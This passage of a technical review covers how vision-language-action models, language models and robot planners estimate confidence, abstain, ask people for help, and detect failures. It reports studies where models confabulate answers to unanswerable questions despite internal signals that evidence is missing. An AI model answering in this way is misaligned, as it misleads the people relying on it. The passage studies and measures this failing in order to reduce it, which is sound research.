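The researchers tested four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, which has several sets of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran 500 trials for each model on each task set. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error before the first movement tended to be lower on the task sets where the robot succeeded more often. The pattern was less clear for UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens don't each correspond to one dimension of movement. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable VLA is also better calibrated.

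Rewording an instruction can change the agent's confidence even if the meaning stays the same. To reduce this effect, Zollo and Zemel had a language model rephrase each instruction in 20 ways, then averaged the robot's confidence across the versions. The robot still followed the original instruction. Averaging reduced calibration error in five of six tests, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. A computer can process the 20 versions in parallel, so the delay may be small.

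They also found that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions of movement. Nearly every training demonstration opens or closes the gripper, for example, while a large rotation of the wrist may be rare. They therefore rescaled each dimension separately before averaging:

$$c' = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d q_d + \beta_d)}}.$$

Fitting the parameters $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ to trials with known results lowered calibration error by almost 20% in some cases, compared with methods that rescale only the overall confidence. Each fit used 100 trials, which run quickly in simulation but could take days on a real robot.

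In six tests with OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. Average confidence also differed most between successful and failed attempts around the middle. The late decline makes sense because the token probabilities concern the next movement. After a robot knocks over a bottle, the model may assign high probability to the movement that brings the arm back, even though the task has already failed.

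This suggests checking the confidence again just before the robot touches something. In an example with a wine bottle, Zollo and Zemel would stop the robot if its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its gripper was within a few inches of an object. In one attempt, confidence fell sharply before the robot reached the bottle, which it later knocked over, so the rule could have prevented the accident. In another, the rule would have stopped an attempt that succeeded. The researchers measured the stage as a share of the attempt's final length, which isn't known until the attempt ends, so a practical version would need another way to estimate progress.

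All these tests used models fine-tuned for the simulated tasks, mostly under conditions close to those in training. The tests included no sensor noise, worn grippers or hardware faults. The method doesn't apply directly to VLAs that generate continuous movements instead of choosing tokens.

The main weakness of token probabilities for judging physical knowledge is that they reflect how familiar a movement is in the given situation. If a VLA learned to lift cartons from demonstrations with light ones, it may assign a high probability to its usual grip on a heavy carton that looks the same. Rephrasing the instruction won't reveal the problem, because all 20 versions come with the same picture.

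### Classifiers trained on hidden states

A developer who can run the model on their own computers can also read its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$. The developer fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples so that the sum is high for, say, unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones.

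Pramono and colleagues trained such probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight VLM, using the videos and questions from TRAPSBench. They recorded the model's hidden states for all 2,808 items, trained a probe on one of the benchmark's four sets, and tested it on another. The table shows six of the twelve train-test combinations. An AUROC of 0.91 means that if we pick one answerable and one unanswerable item at random, the probe gives the unanswerable one the higher score 91% of the time.

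| Training set | Test set | AUROC | AUROC where the model confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event behind a wall | False premise | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Event behind a wall | Detail nobody could see | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Chaotic, cut short | Event behind a wall | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Event behind a wall | Chaotic, cut short | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Detail nobody could see | Chaotic, cut short | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| False premise | Detail nobody could see | 0.57 | 0.51 |

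The last column includes only the unanswerable items to which the model had given a definite answer, together with their answerable partners. In most cases the probe did almost as well on these items, so it wasn't just detecting that the model was about to abstain. Two other small open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, gave broadly similar results.

Pramono and colleagues then changed the hidden states while the model was running. They took the average hidden state for unanswerable items, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction $v$, which they added at one layer:

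$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

With a prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer, adding the direction at $\alpha = 10$ raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate on answerable items from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the direction lowered abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. Each direction was tested on items from a different set than the one it was derived from.

### Whether the model knows and fails to say

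Pramono and colleagues conclude that VLMs detect when evidence is missing but fail to report it. However, the probe may only be responding to a wall. Probes trained and tested on the same set separated answerable from unanswerable items perfectly at every layer, including the first, where the model has done almost no processing. Those probes were probably responding to simple visual differences, and the researchers don't base any claims on them.

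Visibility also mattered in a simpler test, which assigned each item to the closer of two average hidden states. The test caught 89% of the unanswerable videos with an event behind a wall but only 34% of those with a tunnel exit. Among videos that ended too early, it caught 8% of those showing a seesaw and 7% of those showing tumbling dice.

The best evidence against this objection is that the probe transfers from videos to questions. In the false-premise set, the answerable and unanswerable items use the same video and differ only in the question. A probe that detected only walls could not tell them apart, but the probe trained on walls reached 0.91. The last row of the table, however, shows almost no transfer between the two sets of altered questions. This counts against the possibility that the probe detects unusual inputs, such as a wall across the scene or a question about the weight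 of a colour, because such a probe should transfer well between those sets. It also counts against the researchers' explanation, because a general signal for missing evidence should transfer there too.

The AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because Pramono and colleagues chose the best of 37 layers using the labels of the test set. On the smaller sets, choosing the best of 37 independent layers would give a probe with no real ability an AUROC of about 0.56. Luck could therefore explain the 0.57 in the last row but not the 0.91. Layers can also differ for reasons other than luck, so the true inflation is hard to estimate. The bigger problem for developers is that the best layer ranged from the 2nd to the 36th depending on the pair of sets, so they wouldn't know which layer to use for a new kind of task.

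The steering results address the separate worry that a probe may pick up information the model doesn't use. Adding directions from the sets based on scenes with walls raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 75%, while adding equally strong directions from the chaotic sets raised it only to 15%.

A good probe and a strong steering effect didn't always go together. The probe trained on chaotic videos recognised videos with walls well (AUROC 0.88), but adding the chaotic direction made the model abstain on only 2% of the answerable items in that set. In the reverse case, the probe did worse (0.76), but steering raised abstention from 18% to 90%. The probes and the steering used different layers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason not to treat a high AUROC as proof that the model uses the information.

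Under the standard prompt, which doesn't mention abstention, adding the direction raised abstention on answerable items from 0% to 1% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 13% to 50% in LLaVA. Pramono and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as a barrier between what the model represents and what it outputs, and they acknowledge that this barrier differs between model families. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge rather than a judgment about evidence.

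Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap in ten text models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions either had no known answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before the first word of the reply, they compared the score of the highest-scoring token for starting an answer with that of the highest-scoring token for starting an abstention. The difference, called the margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

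The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that determine this margin. In the typical model, about 5% of the components mattered, which they called the commit-abstain circuit. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that used the activity of the circuit's components decided correctly whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the margin alone. It also cut false abstentions from 32% to 13%. A classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen components did considerably worse, so it seems to matter which components the classifier uses.

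This account of the mechanism is more detailed than TRAPSBench's, but it has a weakness that Pramono and colleagues partly avoid. An AUROC of 0.81 shows that the margin is usually lower for unanswerable questions, but not that the model detected the problem in the 27% of cases where it answered anyway. The signal may have been absent in those cases. TRAPSBench tests this better by evaluating a probe only on items where the model confabulated.

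In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a confidence signal in the models' reasoning. They gave five open-weight reasoning models maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models gave that reply on only 17 to 54% of the problems. Sometimes a model invented the missing information. Other times it kept reasoning until it reached its length limit, often after noting that something was missing.

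When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and demanded an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point on more than half of the problems where they would otherwise have run out of space. Probes also became better at identifying unanswerable problems as the reasoning progressed, and most were over 80% accurate by the end.

The word "knowingly" in Liu and colleagues' title is probably too strong. A model that has many chances to say "I don't know" may say it once by accident. Liu and colleagues anticipated this and also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which they often did correctly. But asking for an explanation reveals that the problem is flawed, which makes the flaw easier to find than it would be unprompted. The models were also less confident in abstaining on the problems they went on to answer than on those where they abstained. They seem to have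 had only a weak suspicion that the problems they answered were unanswerable.

These experiments make it likely that small open-weight models often represent internally that evidence is missing but don't act on it. The case is strongest when the gap is obvious, as with a wall or an undefined symbol, and weakest for chaotic events that stop before the outcome. Outside researchers can't run the same tests on closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

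### False beliefs that the model holds firmly

None of this shows that a model can detect a false physical belief. Suppose a lathe planner treats a rod's bending as proportional to its length, when it is proportional to the cube of its length. Given that a rod sticking out 100 mm bends by 0.34 mm, the planner predicts that one sticking out 200 mm bends by 0.68 mm, but the true figure is 2.7 mm. The question includes the force, the dimensions and the metal, so a perfect probe for missing evidence would correctly classify it as answerable, and the planner would go ahead with the wrong figure.

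Steering doesn't solve this problem either. Adding a direction to a model's hidden states can make it abstain, but this doesn't show that the hidden states move in that direction when one of the model's beliefs is false. If a developer added the direction on every task, the planner would also abstain more often on questions it could answer correctly. Nguyen and colleagues state that their work doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

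A developer could instead train a probe on whether the model's own answers were right or wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain why this may fail for firm beliefs. They had two small language models complete factual statements and divided the errors into two groups. Some were guesses about subjects the model had little information about. Others came from a strong but misleading association, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the name and the city often appear together.

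To tell association-driven errors from guesses, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In the Llama model they tested, existing detectors recognised guesses with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but association-driven errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. The hidden states for association-driven errors looked much like those for correct answers. The researchers conclude that hidden states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

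Advice about machining could go wrong in the same way. Textbooks often mention tailstocks together with long, thin parts, so a model may suggest one as readily for a thin piece of brass as for a steel shaft, even though the tailstock can bend the brass. This is an analogy, since the experiments covered facts about people and other entities from the Wikidata database.

A probe on hidden states may also add little to what a developer can learn from the model's output, even if the probe performs well on its own. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong error detector from information in the output. Adding hidden states raised the detector's AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

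A fair test would measure how well a signal separates the physical questions the agent reliably gets wrong from those it reliably gets right. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does something similar for numerical questions in finance by testing probes on confident answers. A first attempt in physics could use TRAPSBench's answerable dice videos, where the models usually named the wrong colour instead of abstaining. A probe that gave those wrong answers the same scores as the right ones would not help identify firm false beliefs, even if it detected walls well.

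## Setting a threshold for asking a person

An agent that estimates its confidence also needs a threshold below which it stops and asks a person. The threshold from the section on scoring works only if the estimates match the real chances of success, and raw estimates often don't. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from solved examples, and it works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo, for "know when you don't know".

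In the paper's main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". The counter has two bowls on it, one plastic and one metal. The person hasn't said which one they mean, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

### From probabilities to a question

KnowNo first has the language model write four different options for the next step. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. As in the multiple-choice method from the previous section, the system uses the probability the model assigns to each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option.

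A sentence's probability shrinks with every extra word, so comparing options by the probability of their full text puts longer options at a disadvantage. Comparing the probabilities of the letters that label the options avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues tried sentence probabilities on instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", where the options differed most in length. With sentence probabilities, the robot had to ask every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

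To set the cut-off, the robot's owner needs a calibration set, which is a collection of solved example tasks from the same mix that the robot will meet. For each task, KnowNo computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely. With $N$ solved tasks and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

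$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

In a new task, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks for help, normally by having a person choose from the set.

Suppose the owner has 19 solved tasks and permits an error rate of 15%. Then $k = 20 \times 0.85 = 17$. If the 17th smallest score is 0.62, an option needs a probability of at least 0.38 to stay. With four options for simplicity, the microwave task might look like this:

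| Option | Probability | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.06 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

### What the guarantee promises

The method assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the 19 solved ones and that the order of the 20 tasks carries no information (statisticians call such tasks exchangeable). The new task's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has a 17/20, or 85%, chance of being among the 17 lowest, in which case the correct option passes the cut-off. Ties between scores can only raise this chance. Papers on conformal prediction call it "coverage", but that word has a different meaning in selective prediction,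 so it is clearer to speak of a miss rate of at most 15%.

The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the robot then asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E whatever the options were. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

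A lower permitted error rate requires more solved tasks. For a rate of 1%, the owner needs at least 99. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $N$, so no score can serve as the threshold and every option has to stay in the set.

There is a catch for an owner who calibrates once and then keeps the threshold. The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the owner might have collected, and some of those sets are unlucky. With 19 solved tasks, about one set in a hundred would lead to a true miss rate above 37%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a version of the guarantee for a single calibration set. With a probability of $1-\delta$ over the choice of the set, the chance that the correct option stays is at least

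$$\text{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat{\epsilon} \rfloor,$$

where $\text{Beta}^{-1}$ is the quantile of a beta distribution and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is a stricter error rate that the owner uses for the calibration. Ren and colleagues chose 400 solved tasks and $\delta = 0.01$. To be 99% sure of a miss rate below 15%, an owner with 400 tasks has to calibrate for about 11%. Labelling that many examples took the researchers an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and about four hours for tasks with several.

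### Plans with several steps

A threshold that is good enough for one decision may be too loose for a whole plan. If the correct option stays in the set 95% of the time at each of ten independent steps, it stays in the set at all ten in only 60% of plans. Real steps aren't independent, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before, so the owner can't treat them as separate examples.

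Ren and colleagues treat each run as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. If that probability passes the cut-off, the correct action passes at every other step too. The robot can therefore apply the same cut-off at every step without knowing what comes later.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, show what happens without this precaution. They studied models that follow written directions through a building, one junction at a time. When they calibrated on single steps pooled from all routes, with a permitted error rate of 30%, two common scoring rules kept only the top-ranked action for two of the four models, so a robot using such a threshold would never ask for help. They also calibrated on one score per route, taken from its worst step. The share of routes where the kept actions included the correct one at every step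 then came within 0.2 percentage points of the target, averaged over 300 random splits of the data. That share fell below the target in buildings missing from the calibration set, a problem discussed in the next section.

### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues had a simulated robot arm rearrange three blocks and three bowls, with a permitted error rate of 15%. The arm asked a person for help in 18% of tasks where the instruction used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69% where it gave a vague position, such as "next to", and in 79% where it gave a vague number.

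They then tested two real robots. The first, an arm, sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's likes and dislikes. The second, a mobile robot, handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Task | Robot | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
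| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets in both tests, and asking a person raised the success rate a lot. But a robot that needs a person in 92% of its runs doesn't save much supervision, and this one still failed about a quarter of the time, as its target allowed.

The figure is high partly because the arm had information about only some of the person's preferences. It could not work out whether they liked carrots, for example, so asking was the right response. The figure also depends on the number of steps. The arm asked at 58% of steps, so with three items to sort, it would ask at least one question in 93% of runs if the steps were independent ($1 - 0.42^3$).

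A simpler method, which adds options from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to a chosen total, did worse. When that total was set to give about the same share of correct plans, the robot asked in every sorting run and in 81% of the kitchen tasks.

In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because its movements succeeded about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution.

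### Physical facts outside the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the finished task only if three more assumptions hold: the planner receives a correct description of the scene, the robot can carry out the chosen action, and the person chooses the right option whenever it is in the set.

Ren and colleagues arranged their experiments so that the first two would mostly hold. The camera software confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so they avoided putting these on the table together. They stuck clear tape on the toy doughnut and waffle to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. For hard tasks, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the robot followed scripted movements and received the positions of the objects. These choices are reasonable in a test of ambiguous instructions, but an agent may lack physical facts such as whether a suction cup will hold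 a waffle, and the tape removed that one from the test.

Even in the microwave example, the robot asks because the instruction is ambiguous, and it would also ask if both bowls were plastic. If the metal bowl were the only one on the counter, the instruction would be clear, and the robot would ask only if the model gave enough probability to another option, such as "an option not listed here". Asking also relies on the assumption about the person, since someone who doesn't know that metal is dangerous in a microwave may well choose the metal bowl.

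A bigger limitation is that the guarantee is an average over all tasks. Suppose 90% of a workshop's tasks are familiar to the planner, which misses the correct option in 2% of them, and the other 10% are unfamiliar, with a miss rate of 80%. The overall miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.098.$$

This is within a 15% target, although the planner gets four out of five unfamiliar tasks wrong. No assumption has failed, because the calibration set can contain the same mix of tasks as the robot faces in use. The owner could set separate thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but only if someone can recognise an unfamiliar task before the robot acts. A calibration set of 400 tasks would contain about 40 unfamiliar ones, enough for a 15% target, and the planner would then ask about most unfamiliar tasks.

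A model that firmly holds a false belief may not ask a question. For example, Karvonen asked models to machine a slender brass part. A planner might give a probability of 0.93 to supporting the free end with a tailstock, which can bend the part, and 0.04 to starting with a thicker bar. Only the tailstock option exceeds a cut-off of 0.38, so the planner goes ahead without asking.

Errors like this can also leave the threshold unchanged. If the planner is confidently wrong on two of the 19 solved tasks, those two have the highest scores, so the 17th smallest score can still be 0.62. A third such error would raise the 17th smallest score to about 0.96 and lower the cut-off to 0.04. The planner would then ask about the brass part, but also about many tasks it gets right. The owner can tell from the low cut-off that the model is often confidently wrong, but not which of its answers are wrong.

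Feliren and colleagues vary the cut-off with the model's confidence at each step, which doesn't help with this problem. In their simplest version, with a threshold of 0.5, an option needs a probability of 0.20 to stay in the set when the most probable option has 0.40, and 0.45 when the most probable option has 0.90. Higher confidence therefore makes it harder for a second option to stay in the set and cause a question.

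The success figures also include some lucky guesses. In one kitchen task, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. This was confabulation, because the robot had no information that favoured either drawer. The person happened to mean the top one, so the test counted as a success. Ren and colleagues point to this case as a sign that the model is biased towards top drawers.

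### Checking whether an action can work

Two later systems address physical knowledge more directly. In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, Mullen and Manocha (2024) also ask the language model whether each option is possible and safe in the scene. They multiply the option's probability by the probability that the model answers "true". If the probability of "true" is 0.05 for the metal bowl, that option drops from 0.41 to about 0.02 and leaves the prediction set. The robot then heats the plastic bowl without asking. They can also set an option's probability to zero if it mentions an object that isn't in the scene.

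In tests on a real robot with GPT-4, this reduced the need for help by over a third compared with KnowNo, at a success rate of 70%. Mullen and Manocha compared the two systems across a range of cut-offs without calibrating one, so the reduction comes without a guarantee for any particular cut-off. The second question goes to the same model, so a planner that recommends a tailstock for thin brass will probably also say that using one is possible and safe.

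*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movement sequences, and a world model, a network trained to predict what the camera would see, predicts the result of each. A VLM describes these results in words, and a second VLM chooses either the description that fits the instruction or "none of the above".

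If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over and guide the arm, and it later learns from the correction. Separating these two requests is useful because a clearer instruction won't help a robot that can't do the task.

The second VLM also has to consider what the person could have meant. One instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all ten movements end in the right-hand hole, a VLM tends to accept one of them and overlook that the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the VLM list the possible intentions first and then judge the movements against each.

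The robot was calibrated on 80 cases with a target of 85%. On ambiguous instructions, it succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than a robot that didn't ask, but this was a difference of only three runs out of 20 per condition. On two real tasks, people had to step in for 5 to 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 16 to 26% when it instead asked for help whenever several copies of its control model disagreed.

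The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen, so it now depends on the world model. Yuan and colleagues trained the world model for the real robot on 350 recorded attempts with a cup or a table leg. A world model trained only on light objects may predict an ordinary lift for a heavy one, and the VLM would then choose confidently from ten wrong descriptions.

### Reducing the number of questions

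Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the robot ask people less often, while keeping the guarantee, by having it consult a second language model first. Their system, *ConformalNL2LTL*, translates instructions such as "Never pick up crate 8" into logical formulas for a robot. It estimates confidence from the agreement among ten GPT-4o answers, so it doesn't need token probabilities. If several answers pass the cut-off, DeepSeek v3 produces its own set, and the system keeps only the answers that appear in both sets.

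At a target of 99%, the share of instructions that needed a person at least once fell from 36.5% to 4%, while the success rate stayed about the same. But translating an instruction requires no physical facts. For a physical question, a second model would help if its knowledge gaps differ from the first model's, but if both models make the same factual error, the wrong answer will stay in both sets.

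In *CoFineLLM* (November 2025), Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) train the planner itself to produce smaller prediction sets. During training they regularly recompute the cut-off $\delta$ and add a penalty to the usual training objective. For an example where the correct action has probability $p_y$ and the strongest wrong action has $p_{\max}$, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ p_{\max} - \delta) \quad \text{if } p_y \ge \delta, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

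In the microwave example, the cut-off is 0.38 and the metal bowl has 0.41, so the penalty is 0.03. Training then pushes the metal bowl below the cut-off, and the robot no longer needs to ask. If the correct action isn't in the set, the penalty is zero, and only the usual objective applies, which raises the probability of the correct action. (In practice, a smooth curve replaces the sharp condition on $p_y$.)

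Wang and colleagues tested this on a small open-weight model, Gemma3-1B, in a simulated grid world where an agent fetches keys, balls and boxes. Before training, the model was confidently wrong so often that all six possible actions stayed in the set, and it needed help at every step. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that includes the penalty.

| Target | Steps with a question: ordinary | With penalty | Missions without any question: ordinary | With penalty |
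|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

At the 95% target, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which cut the share of steps with a question from 100% to 12.7%. The penalty helped most at the lower targets, but at 96% it made almost no difference to the share of missions without a question. That is a drawback for physical work, where an owner who fears irreversible damage will want a high target.

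The penalty also helped in a differently sized grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, where the share of steps on which the agent asked a question fell from 11.7% to 6%. The agent had the same four kinds of mission there, so this is a fairly mild test of unfamiliar tasks. Nothing in either grid depends on weight, friction or stiffness, and the results don't show whether such training would give a planner the physical facts it lacks.

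A robot can also respond to uncertainty without involving a person. In *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed, and GPT-5 Nano scores the directions it could take. If no direction passes the cut-off, the robot goes back and tries another route. This suits navigation because a robot can usually undo a wrong turn, but it wouldn't help after an irreversible step such as a cut on a lathe.

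Chen and colleagues calibrated their cut-off on 500 simulated searches, aiming to keep a successful route in 70% of cases. The resulting cut-off was 0.06, low enough to exclude only the least promising directions. Success still rose from 81% to 86% in one set of simulated homes and from 68.5% to 77% in another. In two real apartments it rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, but that is a difference of only four searches out of 24 per method. For the real robot, Chen and colleagues lowered the target to 55% and calibrated in simulation, so even this weaker guarantee holds only if the simulated homes are representative of the real ones.

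## Catching gaps when the task is unfamiliar

A threshold can meet its target one month and fail badly the next if the mix of tasks changes. The planner in the previous section's workshop missed the correct option in 2% of familiar tasks and 80% of unfamiliar ones. With one unfamiliar task in ten, its overall miss rate was 9.8%. If a new customer's orders raise the unfamiliar share to one half, the miss rate becomes

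$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.41.$$

The threshold hasn't changed, and the planner is no worse at either kind of task. But the guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the solved ones. Feliren and colleagues' route-following models had this problem in buildings that weren't in their calibration set.

Distribution shift is a difference between the tasks used for training or calibration and the tasks met in use. It is especially bad for confidence about physical tasks, because a lack of data causes both the gap in knowledge and the misplaced confidence. A model is most likely to lack physical facts about situations that were rare in its training. The agent's owner probably has few solved tasks from those situations too, so recalibration can't correct the model's confidence there.

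Suppose the lathe planner that wrongly treats bending as proportional to length has the correct figure for a rod that sticks out 100 mm. If its owner tests it on rods that stick out 90 to 110 mm, its figures will be at most 23% off. An owner who accepts errors of up to 25% will mark every answer as correct and conclude that the planner's high confidence is justified. But at 200 mm, the planner predicts only a quarter of the true bending, and nothing in the test would have lowered its confidence.

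### What can be new about a task

A common safeguard is to measure input novelty, which is how much a new image or description differs from those the agent has handled before. Whether this helps depends on what has changed.

| What is new | Example | Would a novelty measure notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A green towel instead of a white one | Usually, even if the task is no harder |
| Object or material | A carton of books instead of pillows | Only if the object looks different or the description mentions the change |
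| Body | Worn rubber on the gripper | Only if the change shows up in the camera image or the robot's own sensors |
| Physical regime | A rod that sticks out 200 mm instead of 100 mm | Often not, because the input looks ordinary |

The measure responds to how inputs look, but the result of an action depends on physical properties such as mass, friction and stiffness. A green towel can therefore trigger an alarm even though the robot could fold it as usual, while a heavy carton may not trigger one.

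An owner can improve the measure by giving it the quantities that matter. The rods in the lathe test were 10 mm thick, so their ratios of length to thickness ran from 9 to 11. A 200 mm rod of the same thickness has a ratio of 20, which is clearly outside that range, even though "200 mm" is an ordinary length to read in a workshop. Similarly, a robot that lifts a carton slightly can compare the load on its arm with the loads it has carried before. But someone has to know that the ratio or the load matters, and the planner may not know this.

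### Detectors that learn from successful runs

A failure detector monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm if the attempt seems to be going wrong. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built detectors that learn only from successful runs. This is convenient because people usually train robots on correct demonstrations and can't list every way to fail in advance. The robots ran controllers trained on one task each, such as folding a towel, and had no language model to plan for them.

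The best detector uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise of a standard size. Each observation combines features of the camera images with the robot's joint and gripper readings. The alarm score is the squared size of the network's output, which tends to be too large when an observation is unlike those in the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues used successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of the task, so that at most 5% of similar successful runs should cause an alarm.

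The best scores averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%. An owner should expect somewhat lower accuracy, because these figures use the best of several scoring methods in each test.

The tests with unfamiliar conditions mostly changed the scene's appearance or starting state. In simulation, the researchers moved the camera up 10 cm partway through the task, and thresholds from the familiar setting still worked well. On the real robots, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. Most scoring methods then flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones in some tests. Yet the robot cleaned up the spill with the green towel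 in 52% of runs under one controller and 76% under another.

Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so an alarm may have been reasonable. They also got better results by choosing a new threshold for each new setting. But this took 17 to 20 successful runs in each one, so an owner can't do this on the first day, when the risk is probably highest.

The alarms often came when the failure was already visible, for example as a part slipped from the gripper or a hammer fell between two robot arms. That is early enough to pick up the part and try again, but too late to keep a glass from breaking. The best score took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, so slow computation didn't cause the delay. An earlier method that compares 256 predicted movements took 1.45 seconds.

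### Detectors that also learn from failures

An unfamiliar task doesn't always lead to failure, and a detector can learn to tell the two apart if it is trained on failed runs as well as successful ones. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) trains such a detector on the internal activity of a VLA. At each step, a small network converts the activity in the VLA's last layer into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up these numbers over the run. It is trained to keep the sum low for successful runs and raise it for failed ones. This requires labeling only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

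They tested whether the detector worked on tasks it hadn't seen. On the real robot, for example, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and reserved three tasks at a time for testing. The table shows how well different signals ranked failed runs above successful ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

| Signal | Simulation: seen tasks | Simulation: reserved tasks | Real robot: seen tasks | Real robot: reserved tasks |
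|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE's trained detector | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Distance from known successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Xu and colleagues' best score, adapted | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Average probability of action tokens | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The drop in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.64 is large in practice. If the scores for successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 15% of successful runs would catch about 70% of failures at 0.87, but only about 30% at 0.64.

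The simulated results look much better, but they are a weaker test of unfamiliar tasks. In three of the four simulated tests, the VLAs had been fine-tuned on the same benchmark that supplied the reserved tasks, so those tasks were new only to the detector. The real robot's VLA had no extra training for the 13 tasks, so its result is probably a better guide to how the detector performs when a task is also unfamiliar to the robot.

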